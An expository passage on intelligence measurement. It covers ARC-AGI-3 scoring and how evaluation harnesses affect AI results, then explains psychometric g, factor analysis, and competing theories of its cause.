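The grid puzzles fix the amount of experience in advance, whereas ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, measures it. The test-taker plays unfamiliar games on a 64 × 64 grid without instructions and has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same mechanics into harder puzzles. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organizers run themselves, and 55 private ones for the competition.

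In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a completed level is found by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the test-taker's number and squaring the result, with a limit on the bonus for beating the baseline. Every action counts, whether the test-taker is exploring or carrying out a plan. If the baseline is 40 actions, a system that takes 50 gets 64%, and one that takes 80 gets 25%. Later levels count for more.

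The number of actions is a rough substitute for experience in Chollet's formula. It leaves out thinking between actions and anything a model learned before the game began. A language model's training on vast amounts of text therefore does not count against its efficiency score, although it may well help the model succeed. The baseline only partly corrects for this, since people also bring years of experience to the test.

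The first scores were 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra reached 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. With that harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline was the median number of actions among people who completed the level, in tests of about 500 members of the public.

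Once the best models had worked out a game's mechanics, they generally played about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions even after it could finish the games. The result also depends on which resource we count. Astra's best run was more efficient than people per action but much less efficient per dollar. It cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

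OpenAI's later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal adds that it used the reasoning-preserving harness. The separate ARC-AGI-3 competition is harder in other ways because entries run without internet access and within nine hours (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026). The 2026 winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

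ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not treat a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules, no element of chance and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. Keeping the games secret stops developers from training on the answers, but they could still build similar games and train on those, so it is impossible to tell from the scores how much of the rapid improvement came from such practice.

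### Where the system ends

ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between requests, it keeps only the notes the model writes. The other harness, the *provider adapter*, also keeps OpenAI's hidden record of the model's reasoning, and condenses long conversations so that the model can continue from earlier work. The table gives Astra's scores at several reasoning settings.

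| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. Other models show similar gaps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the same two changes on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports 99.95% for Anthropic's Opus 5, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The higher figure presumably comes from the public games, since the organizers run the semi-private ones. Developers can adjust a harness to suit games they have seen.

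A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only brief notes would also play worse. A person's memory is clearly part of the system under test. For a language model, engineers decide what to keep in memory, so a tester has to decide whether the harness belongs to the agent or to its environment. Astra with the adapter and Astra without it are two agents with different abilities if the harness belongs to the agent, but one agent in two environments, one much harder than the other, if it belongs to the environment. Legg and Hutter's formula can be used with either choice but does not determine which to make.

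Bennett considers this a general problem with treating intelligence as a property of software. He writes success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that runs it and f₃ is the environment that determines whether it succeeds. Changing f₂ or f₃ can change the result, so he calls claims based on f₁ alone pointless. Astra's scores support the first part of this argument, because the model was the same in both harnesses. But "pointless" is too strong, because when ARC Prize gives every model the same harness, we can still learn something about the models from differences in their scores, at least under those conditions.

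Chollet's definition suggests judging a harness by how much information about the task it contains. Keeping a model's own reasoning adds almost no information about the rules of an unfamiliar game, so it does not supply skill the way a built-in solution would. 99.9% is therefore the fairer score for comparing Astra with people, who remember what they were thinking. If a harness included a maze solver written by engineers, however, part of the skill would be the engineers'.

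ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In one maze game with guards, Astra wrote a maze solver, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. These are skill programs in Chollet's sense, and Astra produced them itself, so they are evidence of its ability to learn. But the human players could not run code, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

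## The general factor in human test scores

Unlike Legg and Hutter or Chollet, psychologists developed their concept of general intelligence by starting with correlations between people's test scores and asking what the tests had in common.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

At the start of the twentieth century, mental tests seemed to have little in common. At Columbia University, Clark Wissler found an average correlation of only 0.06 between students' results on laboratory tests and their standing in their courses. Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, blamed poor methods for results like this. The Columbia examiners had seen students three at a time for 45 minutes, during which they gave them 22 tests and recorded the shape of their noses, ears and lips.

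Spearman tested children at a village school and boys at a preparatory school. One test measured the smallest difference in pitch that a child could hear. At the preparatory school, he compared the results with the boys' class ranks in four subjects and in music. "English" covered every lesson taught in English, including history and geography. The pitch figures in the table come from 22 boys who were taking music lessons.

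| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music | Loading on *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | | | | | | | 0.96 |
| French | 0.83 | | | | | | 0.88 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | | 0.80 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | | 0.75 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | | 0.67 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | | 0.65 |

Every correlation is positive. This is called the positive manifold, which the encyclopedia article *g factor (psychometrics)* quotes a writer as calling "arguably the most replicated result in all psychology". The correlations also shrink or stay the same going down each column, except that maths correlates slightly more strongly with music than with pitch. Spearman called this ordering a hierarchy. He inferred that all the activities draw on "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", some more than others, and that each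 also has a specific element of its own. He did not try to establish what the common function was. He also found an exception for activities that closely resemble each other, such as two Latin exercises, which had something in common that they did not share with two French ones.

Measurement error weakens correlations, so Spearman devised a correction for it. In the village school, tests of the senses had an average correlation of 0.38 with rankings of the children's intelligence. The rankings correlated with each other at 0.55, and the tests with each other at 0.25. The corrected correlation is 0.38/√(0.55 × 0.25), or slightly more than 1. After averaging this with other estimates, he concluded that whatever the senses have in common is identical to general intelligence.

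Spearman checked his correction formula by having a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The numbers they hit correlated at 0.52, and the formula raised this to 1.00, the correct value. This is good evidence for the formula, but the village sample had only 24 children. If the sensory tests had correlated with each other at 0.35 instead of 0.25, the corrected figure would have been 0.87. The positive correlations are much better supported than the claim of perfect identity.

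### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from a *correlation matrix*, a table like Spearman's. To keep the arithmetic simple, we rescale every test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The *one-factor model* then says that each person's score on a test is

score = loading × *g* + specific part

Here *g* is an unobserved variable, also with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The specific part includes measurement error. By assumption, it is uncorrelated with *g* and with the specific part of any other test. The *loading* is the correlation between the test and *g*, and its square is the share of the test's variance that *g* accounts for.

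Under these assumptions, two tests can correlate only through *g*, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. A computer estimates the loadings that best reproduce the whole correlation matrix. The remaining differences between the observed and predicted correlations are the *residuals*, and large residuals suggest that the model needs another factor.

The loadings in the table above come from the encyclopedia article *g factor psychometrics*. For French and pitch, the model predicts a correlation of 0.88 × 0.67, or 0.59, and the observed value is 0.65. This residual of 0.06 is the largest in the table, so the six loadings reproduce the 15 correlations quite well. The model also explains the hierarchy, because a test with a higher loading should correlate more strongly with every other test.

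Positive correlations do not guarantee that the model fits. In the earlier example of five people, vocabulary correlated with arithmetic at 0.71 and with puzzles at 0.64, while arithmetic and puzzles correlated at only 0.35. To reproduce these three correlations, *g* would have to account for about 130% of the variance in vocabulary (0.71 × 0.64 / 0.35).

Suppose that four tests all correlate with each other at 0.5. If each test has a loading of √0.5, or about 0.71, on *g*, the product of any two loadings is 0.5. The one-factor model therefore reproduces the correlations exactly, and *g* accounts for half the variance in each test.

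*Principal component analysis* gives a different figure for the same tests. A principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores. The first one has the largest variance possible when the squares of the weights add up to 1. Here each test gets a weight of 1/2. The plain sum of the four scores has a variance of 10, of which 4 comes from the tests themselves and 6 from the correlations (12 × 0.5, since each pair counts twice). Halving the scores divides this by four, so the first component has a variance of 2.5, which is the *first eigenvalue* of the correlation matrix. The total variance of the four tests is 4, so the first component accounts for 62.5% of it.

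The component's share is higher than the factor's 50% because the component summarizes all the variance in the scores, including some that is specific to each test, while a factor accounts only for what the tests share. The component's loadings are about 0.79, which would imply correlations of 0.625 instead of 0.5. If the four tests were uncorrelated, the first component would still account for 25% of their variance, while a general factor would account for none. The gap narrows as tests are added. With 20 tests that all correlate at 0.5, the first component's share is 52.5%.

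A perfect fit does not prove that a single cause exists, since several mechanisms without one can produce the same matrix.

### Thurstone and the choice of rotation

In the 1930s, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone analysed a large set of tests and described about seven *primary abilities*, such as verbal comprehension, number, memory and spatial visualization, with no general factor above them. Much of his disagreement with Spearman arose because many sets of loadings fit a matrix equally well when it needs more than one factor. Moving from one set to another is called *rotation*.

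Suppose there are two verbal tests and two spatial tests. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.6, and tests of different kinds at 0.3. With two factors, the predicted correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on the first factor plus the product of their loadings on the second. Both solutions below reproduce every correlation.

| Solution | Factor | Verbal tests | Spatial tests |
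|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | First | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| | Second | 0.39 | −0.39 |
| Rotated | First | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| | Second | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The unrotated solution has a general factor and a second factor that contrasts verbal with spatial ability. The rotated solution has one mainly verbal factor and one mainly spatial factor. Thurstone preferred rotated solutions like this one, in which each test depends on as few factors as possible. Both solutions fit the scores equally well, so we cannot tell from the scores which is right.

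But rotation cannot remove the correlation of 0.3 between verbal and spatial tests. In the rotated solution, the small loadings of 0.20 account for it. If we let the factors correlate, these small loadings can be zero. Each test then has a loading of 0.77 on its own factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.5. Factor-analyzing that correlation produces a general factor again, one level up. Thurstone eventually accepted a general factor of this kind.

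The size of *g* also depends on the solution. In the unrotated solution, the general factor accounts for 45% of each test's variance. In the two-level solution, if both abilities depend on *g* equally, each has a loading of √0.5, or about 0.71, on it. A test's loading on *g* is then 0.77 × 0.71, or 0.55, and *g* accounts for only 30% of the variance. Thurstone and Spearman could therefore agree on all the data and still disagree about how important *g* was. But if verbal and spatial tests had no correlation, the two-level solution would have no *g*.

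### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, divided general intelligence into two broad abilities, fluid and crystallized. *More than "just 1 g"?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) describes *fluid* abilities as those used for abstract reasoning and problem solving, which depend little on prior knowledge. *Crystallized* abilities depend heavily on knowledge, most of which comes from the surrounding culture. A pattern puzzle mainly tests fluid ability, and a vocabulary test mainly tests crystallized ability.

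Cattell proposed that people acquire crystallized ability by investing their fluid ability in learning. This *investment theory* is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is weak. Sarraf and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Ferrer and McArdle, perhaps the most thorough test of the theory, which did not support it.

In studies of many tests at once, the broad fluid factor is often statistically indistinguishable from *g*. Yet among single tests, vocabulary and general knowledge usually have the highest loadings on *g*, above those of abstract puzzles. Both can be true because a test's loading on *g* is its loading on a broad ability multiplied by that ability's loading on *g*. For example, if a puzzle test loads 0.65 on fluid ability and fluid ability loads 1.0 on *g*, the puzzle test loads 0.65 on *g*. If a vocabulary test loads 0.90 on crystallized ability and crystallized ability loads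 only 0.85 on *g*, the vocabulary test still loads about 0.77 on *g*.

Sarraf and colleagues suggest that one short puzzle test can cover only part of fluid reasoning, while a vocabulary test is a good guide to everything a person has learned. They also propose two general factors, although the arithmetic works with a single factor.

### Carroll's three strata

By the 1980s, psychologists had published hundreds of factor analyses, using different tests and methods and often giving similar factors different names. John Carroll re-analysed more than 460 of these data sets and published the results in 1993. Because he used the same general approach throughout, he could tell which factors kept appearing and which came from one researcher's method.

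Carroll arranged abilities in three *strata*, or levels, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and *g* at the top (Floyd, 2013). For example, repeating a list of digits depends on memory span, a narrow ability. Memory span is part of short-term memory, a broad ability that correlates with the other broad abilities through *g*. The *Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory* combines this hierarchy with the broad abilities described by Cattell and his student John Horn, including fluid reasoning, crystallized knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed.

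*Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reported a wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with *g* at the top. Horn was a prominent exception, even though the theory bears his name. He thought the general factor was a mixture of distinct abilities, and that the mixture depended on which tests a researcher included. Carroll partly agreed, accepting that the abilities measured in a data set affect the general factor extracted from it.

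### Comparing *g* across test batteries

If Horn was right, different sets of tests should produce different general factors. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) tested this with 436 adults, most of them twins who had grown up apart or the twins' spouses and relatives. Over six days, the participants took 42 tests in three sets that different psychologists had designed. One set emphasized inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another emphasized nonverbal reasoning and visual patterns, and the third was the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test.

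Johnson and colleagues found a separate *g* for each set. The estimated correlations between these three factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) describes a replication with five sets of tests.

These figures apply to the factors, after the model has removed measurement error and everything specific to a single test. People's total scores on the three sets would agree less closely. All three sets were also broad, so the result does not show that a narrow set, such as ten vocabulary tests, would produce the same *g*. But it is strong evidence against the view that *g* changes substantially with each psychologist's choice of tests.

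An older argument for a stable *g* is weaker. Ree and Earles extracted *g* from one set of tests by several methods and found that the scores correlated at 0.93 or more. Johnson and colleagues point out that this is nearly inevitable. When many tests all correlate positively, any two totals that give every test a positive weight will rank people in almost the same order.

Johnson and colleagues estimate that *g* accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability. It often accounts for less of the variability in a single test. The squared loadings they list average 38% and range from about 10% for tracing a path through a grid of dots to 72% for working out relationships in a family tree. The squared loadings for 11 Wechsler tests in *g factor psychometrics* average 48%. Some of the remaining variability reflects other abilities rather than error. Johnson and colleagues found that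 abilities outside *g*, such as memory span and skill with numbers, also appeared consistently from one set of tests to another.

### Predicting school results

*The Relative Importance of Intelligence and Motivation as Predictors of School Achievement* (Kriegbaum, Becker and Spinath, 2018) combined 74 studies with a total of 80,145 students. Achievement correlated at 0.44 with intelligence and 0.27 with motivation. Intelligence alone therefore accounts for about 19% of the variance in achievement, and the two together account for 24%.

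The link is stronger when researchers compare factors instead of single measures. Kaufman (2012) extracted one *g* from cognitive tests and another from tests of school subjects, and found an average correlation of 0.83 between the two. This is probably higher than 0.44 partly because a factor leaves out much of the measurement error in single scores. School grades may also reflect things that achievement tests miss, such as whether a student hands in homework.

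Specific abilities sometimes add less to predictions than people expect. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* (Cucina, Byle and Burtnick, 2025) used data from Project TALENT, a study of more than 300,000 American high school students. According to PsyPost's *General intelligence and a strong work ethic are the best predictors*, knowledge of mathematics did not improve predictions of college grades, which surprised the researchers. However, the data are old, and the students reported their own grades.

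### The dispute over job performance

For decades, the standard estimate of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Recent estimates are much lower. Most of the disagreement over these estimates is about a correction for range restriction.

Suppose that test scores and later performance correlate at 0.50 among all the applicants for a job, and the employer hires the half with the best scores. Test scores vary less among the people hired, with a standard deviation only 60% as large as among all applicants, and the correlation falls to about 0.33. A researcher who can study only the people hired should therefore correct 0.33 up to 0.50 to estimate the correlation among all applicants.

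But if the employer had hired by interview, the employees' test scores would have varied almost as much as the applicants', and 0.33 would need little correction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that this is the usual situation in studies that test current employees. They calculate that hiring by a method other than the test usually leaves at least 90% of the standard deviation of the applicants' scores. Earlier reviews had nevertheless applied large corrections to all their studies. Without this overcorrection, the estimate for mental ability fell to 0.31, and structured interviews became the best predictor on average.

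*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) covers 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people in total. The average correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after it. Estimates of how much of the variance in job performance is explained by general cognitive ability have dropped from 26% to 10% to 5%.

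Critics of the lower estimates have defended the larger corrections. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, point out that the test scores of workers in the older studies had a standard deviation only 67% as large as the whole workforce's. They argue that nobody who thinks hiring barely restricted the range has given a good explanation for this difference. Another reply, *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, objects to combining simple and complex jobs, because mental ability predicts performance better in complex ones. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, the defenders of the lower estimates say they support the correction wherever researchers have the information to make it properly.

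Cucina and Hayes also question how the studies measured performance. Most used supervisors' ratings, which can depend on office politics and on how much of the work a supervisor sees. In data that Hunter published in 1983, mental ability correlated at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings but at 0.49 with hands-on tests of the job. This comparison is their best argument because neither figure includes the disputed correction. It suggests that *g* may predict fairly well whether people can do a task but only poorly what their supervisors think of them.

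Hiring may also have changed. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability*, analysed 649 correlations from four periods. Mental ability accounted for as much as 42.3% of the variance in older, corrected data and as little as 2.6% in recent data. They attribute the drop to rising education. When employers require a degree, applicants are more alike in mental ability before anyone tests them. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) continued the argument in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

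### A ranking within a population

Intelligence defined as *g* is a person's position in a population, estimated from a particular set of tests. On the usual IQ scale, 115 means one standard deviation above the average of a reference group. The same answers would earn a different score against a more educated group. Johnson and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of tests matters less than the choice of population, at least when the tests are diverse.

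Such a ranking does not show what a mind needs to have any intelligence at all. Everyone who took those 42 tests could understand instructions, recognize drawings and remember for a few minutes what they were trying to do. No test would be possible without these abilities. But if everyone has an ability to the same degree, it adds no variance to the scores, so factor analysis cannot detect it.

Adding people who lack such an ability could change the general factor completely. Suppose two tests are uncorrelated in a large group of people. Researchers then add a small group, 10% of the total, who cannot follow the instructions and score three standard deviations lower on average on both tests. Even if the tests are also uncorrelated within this group, they will correlate at about 0.45 in the combined population. The ability to follow instructions now looks like a strong general factor.

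## What causes the general factor

The general factor in the last example came from a small group who could not follow the instructions. The general factor in ordinary test scores needs another explanation, and whether *g* can define intelligence depends on that explanation.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes *psychometric g*, a statistical pattern in a set of scores, from *psychological g*, a single capacity or cause that would explain why the tests correlate. Hardly anyone disputes psychometric *g*. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) points out that when all the correlations are positive, one can always extract a factor with a positive loading on every test. Psychological *g* is a hypothesis about minds or brains. If it is true, *g* may be something each person has; otherwise, *g* only summarizes many separate abilities.

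People who beat most others on vocabulary tests will probably also beat most others on tests of mental rotation (imagining how an object would look from another angle). This correlation does not establish that a person uses the same ability for both. Kovacs and Conway argue that people probably do not, because damage to one part of the brain can impair verbal ability and spare spatial ability, while damage to another part can do the reverse. This is good evidence against a single ability that explains performance on both tests, but weaker evidence against a common influence on separate abilities. Such abilities could be impaired separately and still share an influence, just as appliances in a house can break down separately and still share a power supply.

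### A single cause

Spearman thought the common influence was a kind of mental energy. Jensen proposed the speed of mental operations, and the psychologist Hans Eysenck emphasized how efficiently nerves transmit signals. The more recent parieto-frontal integration theory identifies *g* with a network of regions in the brain's parietal and frontal lobes. In the simplest version of these theories, people differ in one quantity, and those with more of it do better at everything. For example, a person with faster mental operations can fit more of them into a timed test, whether the questions are about words or shapes.

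Many quantities correlate with *g*, but none comes close to accounting for all of it. Kovacs and Conway report that the condition of the brain's white matter, which connects distant regions, accounts for about 10% of the variance in *g*. Very simple tasks correlate with IQ at less than 0.30, so each accounts for less than 9% of the variance in IQ. These tasks tend not to correlate with each other, which suggests they contribute to *g* separately.

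Tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, correlate much more strongly with the general factor, with correlations as high as 0.80. But working memory depends on several processes, such as updating information and ignoring distractions, so it may be an important part of the explanation without being a single cause.

### Thomson's independent elements

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that a general factor can arise without any general cause. In later versions of this *sampling theory*, the mind contains many small elements, which Thomson called bonds, and each test draws on some of them. Thomson did not say exactly what the bonds were, but allowed that some might be inherited and others learned.

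Suppose there are 1,000 elements that vary independently across people, so being strong in one doesn't predict being strong in another. Each element has a variance of 1, and a test score is the sum of the elements the test uses. If each test uses a random 500 of the elements, its scores have a variance of 500, and any two tests share about 250 elements. Only the shared elements make the scores vary together, so the correlation is about 250/√(500 × 500), or 0.5.

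These are the same correlations that a single common cause with loadings of 0.71 produced in the earlier four-test example. The match also holds when the tests use unequal shares of the elements. Tredoux (2025) shows in *A Gaggle of g's* that tests drawing on shares p₁ and p₂ have an expected correlation of √(p₁p₂). If one test uses 80% of the elements and another uses 20%, their expected correlation is 0.4. A one-factor model gives the same correlation if each test's loading is the square root of its share.

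Tredoux, who sides with Spearman, argues that Thomson's elements are just general intelligence cut into pieces, because each can contribute to any test. The arithmetic partly supports this. In the example, a person's total over all 1,000 elements correlates at 0.71 with every test, and the tests are uncorrelated among people with the same total. The total therefore does everything that *g* does in the one-factor model. But two people can have the same total and be strong in completely different elements, so a researcher looking for a single gene, brain region or process behind *g* would not find one.

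Tredoux also objects that Thomson did not explain how a mind would choose the right elements for a task or combine their results. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) summarizes three other problems that Jensen and Eysenck had raised. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although they should use few elements. Some seemingly unrelated tests correlate more strongly than similar ones, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards. Brain damage sometimes has very specific effects, whereas damage to widely shared elements should impair many abilities. These are good objections to random sampling, but a theory in which some elements are much more widely shared than others could answer at least the first two.

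### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, *mutualism*, in which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child find better strategies, which let the child use memory more efficiently. They compare the mind to a lake. If healthy lakes have clearer water, more fish and more kinds of plants than unhealthy ones, a factor analysis of lakes could produce a general factor. That factor could arise because the water, fish and plants affect each other, without a single underlying cause.

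The model borrows an equation that biologists use for populations of species:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over every other ability j

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing. The number aᵢ sets the pace of growth. Kᵢ is the limit that the ability would reach on its own, which depends on resources such as the size and speed of the relevant neural systems. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. With no help, the second term is zero, and the ability grows until it reaches Kᵢ. With help, it keeps growing until

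xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Suppose a child has only two abilities, memory and vocabulary, each with a limit of 3, and M is 0.5 in both directions. Both abilities reach 6, because 6 = 3 + 0.5 × 6. If another child has a memory limit of 4.5 and the same vocabulary limit, memory reaches 8 and vocabulary reaches 7. The second child ends up with a better vocabulary only because of a better memory. If the two limits vary independently with equal variance across many children, the final abilities correlate at 0.8.

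Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. In one simulation, the abilities did not help each other, but their limits correlated at 0.5, as they might if they shared a common cause. In another, the limits were independent and the abilities helped each other, with every M set to 0.05. Both simulations produced correlations of about 0.5 between abilities, and a one-factor model fitted both sets of scores well. When abilities helped others in their own group more than those in different groups, the scores produced several group factors with a general factor above them, much like the hierarchy in CHC theory.

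People in the second simulation could get high scores for different reasons. One might have high limits for memory, another high limits for language, and a third no low limits. Mutualism also explains why tests in the first three years of life barely predict scores at 18, since the abilities have had little time to influence each other by then. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because infant tests may measure different things from adult tests.

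### Overlapping processes

The *process overlap theory* of Kovacs and Conway keeps Thomson's idea that tests share elements but drops the random sampling. Every test needs processes specific to its content, such as verbal or spatial ones. Most tests also need *executive* processes, which keep a goal in mind, direct attention and suppress distractions. A weakness in executive processes therefore lowers scores on very different tests.

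The theory also says that a strength in one domain cannot fully make up for a weakness in another. For a person attempting a test question, the chance of a correct answer is

P = product over domains of eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), where z = Σ a(θ − b)

The sum covers the processes that the question uses within one domain. Here θ is the person's level on each process, b is the question's difficulty in that domain, and a is how sharply the chance of success rises with θ. A strong process can compensate for a weak one in the same domain because their terms are added, but the probabilities for different domains are multiplied, so the person has to succeed in each domain separately.

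The next table applies this to four people. The first three columns of figures give each person's chance of meeting the executive, verbal and spatial demands of a question. The last two give the chance of answering a verbal or spatial question correctly, which is the executive figure multiplied by the verbal or spatial figure.

| Person | Executive | Verbal | Spatial | Verbal question | Spatial question |
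|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

In this group, everyone with strong verbal processes has weaker spatial ones. But the chances of success on verbal and spatial questions still correlate at 0.53, because both depend on executive processes. Good verbal processes raise the chance of answering a verbal question correctly by 27 percentage points for people with strong executive processes, but by only 12 points for people with weaker ones. Kovacs and Conway use this executive bottleneck to explain why tests correlate more strongly in some populations than in others.

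Their evidence includes experiments by John Duncan and colleagues on *goal neglect*. Participants watched two streams of letters and digits and read out the letters from one side. Near the end of each trial, a sign showed whether to switch sides. Some people repeatedly failed to switch, even though they could recall the instruction afterwards. This failure was almost universal among people who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a test of fluid intelligence, and very rare among those who scored above average. When the experimenters pointed out errors after each trial, people who had neglected the instruction performed normally.

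On this theory, verbal and spatial abilities cause test scores, but *g* results from the overlap between them. Kovacs and Conway (2019) later wrote that using a general factor to explain the correlations creates an "illusion of explanation". They would treat IQ as an index of specific abilities, much as the Dow Jones is an index of share prices.

A reply, *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies* (2016), argues that the theory supports *g* theory instead of opposing it. This argument has some merit, because if nearly every test depends on a small set of executive processes, those processes are fairly general capacities that each person has. The disagreement is then partly about whether several such processes should count as one thing.

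### Evidence beyond the correlations

Factor analysis cannot distinguish between these explanations when they predict the same correlations. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, found that Thomson's model and Spearman's were statistically indistinguishable, although they give radically different accounts of how the brain works. Some versions of mutualism, such as one in which the abilities form a circle and each helps only its neighbours, can be distinguished from every factor model. Test scores could therefore be evidence against a particular version, but not against mutualism in general.

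De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2020) analyzed DNA and scores on seven cognitive tests from UK Biobank, a large health study, with about 11,000 to 332,000 people per test. Genetic influences on the tests all correlated positively. A single genetic factor accounted for 58% of the genetic variance on average, from 9% for reaction time to 95% for a test of executive functioning. The low figure for reaction time is a problem for the theory that *g* is mainly speed, although the executive test was also timed.

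A shared genetic factor does not prove that there is a single cause. In Thomson's model, a gene that affects one element affects every test that uses it. Under mutualism, a gene that raises only the limit for memory also raises vocabulary, as in the example of the two children. If there is a single cause, a gene acting through it should affect each test in proportion to the test's loading. De la Fuente and colleagues found 30 regions of DNA associated with the genetic factor, and only three clearly departed from this pattern. This is some support for a common pathway, but small departures are hard to detect, and genes that affect widely used executive processes could produce a similar pattern. De la Fuente and colleagues say that their findings are not enough to determine the cause.

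There may also be more than one correct explanation. Sarraf and colleagues conclude from a meta-analysis of four genetically informed studies that the direct effects of genes, which bypass the main general factor, are larger on crystallized tests than on fluid ones. They propose that a real common cause underlies fluid ability, while a second, weaker general factor merely summarizes many influences on crystallized ability.

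Mutualism predicts that being ahead in one ability speeds up a child's later development of others. In 2026 Ren and colleagues reported this pattern for associative learning and fluid intelligence in 160 Chinese schoolchildren tested three times. A reanalysis, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, disputes that the data show this pattern.

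A larger study, *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026), found no clear sign of such effects. It tested 313 children in Cyprus three times, a year apart, on attention, working memory and two kinds of reasoning. The children's *g* scores were stable, correlating at more than 0.7 across two years. But after correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 24 possible effects of one ability on later growth in another was statistically significant. This is evidence against abilities strongly boosting each other's growth at these ages, though the study could have missed weak effects or effects earlier in childhood.

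The same results are hard to reconcile with a theory in which *g* drives development. If one cause made all the abilities grow, children who gained more than expected in one ability should also have gained more than expected in the others. But the average correlation between such gains was close to zero in both years. A fixed common cause could still explain why some children stayed ahead of others throughout.

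Training studies may be a better test because researchers can change one ability and see whether the others change too. In another study, Demetriou and colleagues had 155 children aged about 5 to 7 practise three attention tasks over 30 sessions. They used 64 statistical models to look for transfer to untrained abilities and found no effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Under both mutualism and process overlap, we would expect some transfer if the training had improved attention in general. But the children may have learned only how to do those three tasks, and the study had no untrained comparison group.

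Krakauer cites a 2003 study that found evidence for *g* in mice, which have no language or schooling. This makes it less likely that *g* is only a product of human culture, but it does not favour one mechanism over another, since mice could also have overlapping processes or abilities that help each other grow. Koenigshofer (2017) says in *General Intelligence* that many species have general intelligence, meaning an ability to reason and innovate rather than *g*. One raven could show that ability by solving a new problem, but finding *g* in ravens would require testing many of them on several tasks.

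### A population of identical geniuses

A thousand identical copies of a brilliant scientist who is also a gifted linguist and musician would have no psychometric *g*, because their scores, like those of the identical copies of Eve in the earlier example, would not vary. Each copy could still solve an enormous range of problems. Kovacs and Conway make the same point with the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have cognitive abilities but not *g*.

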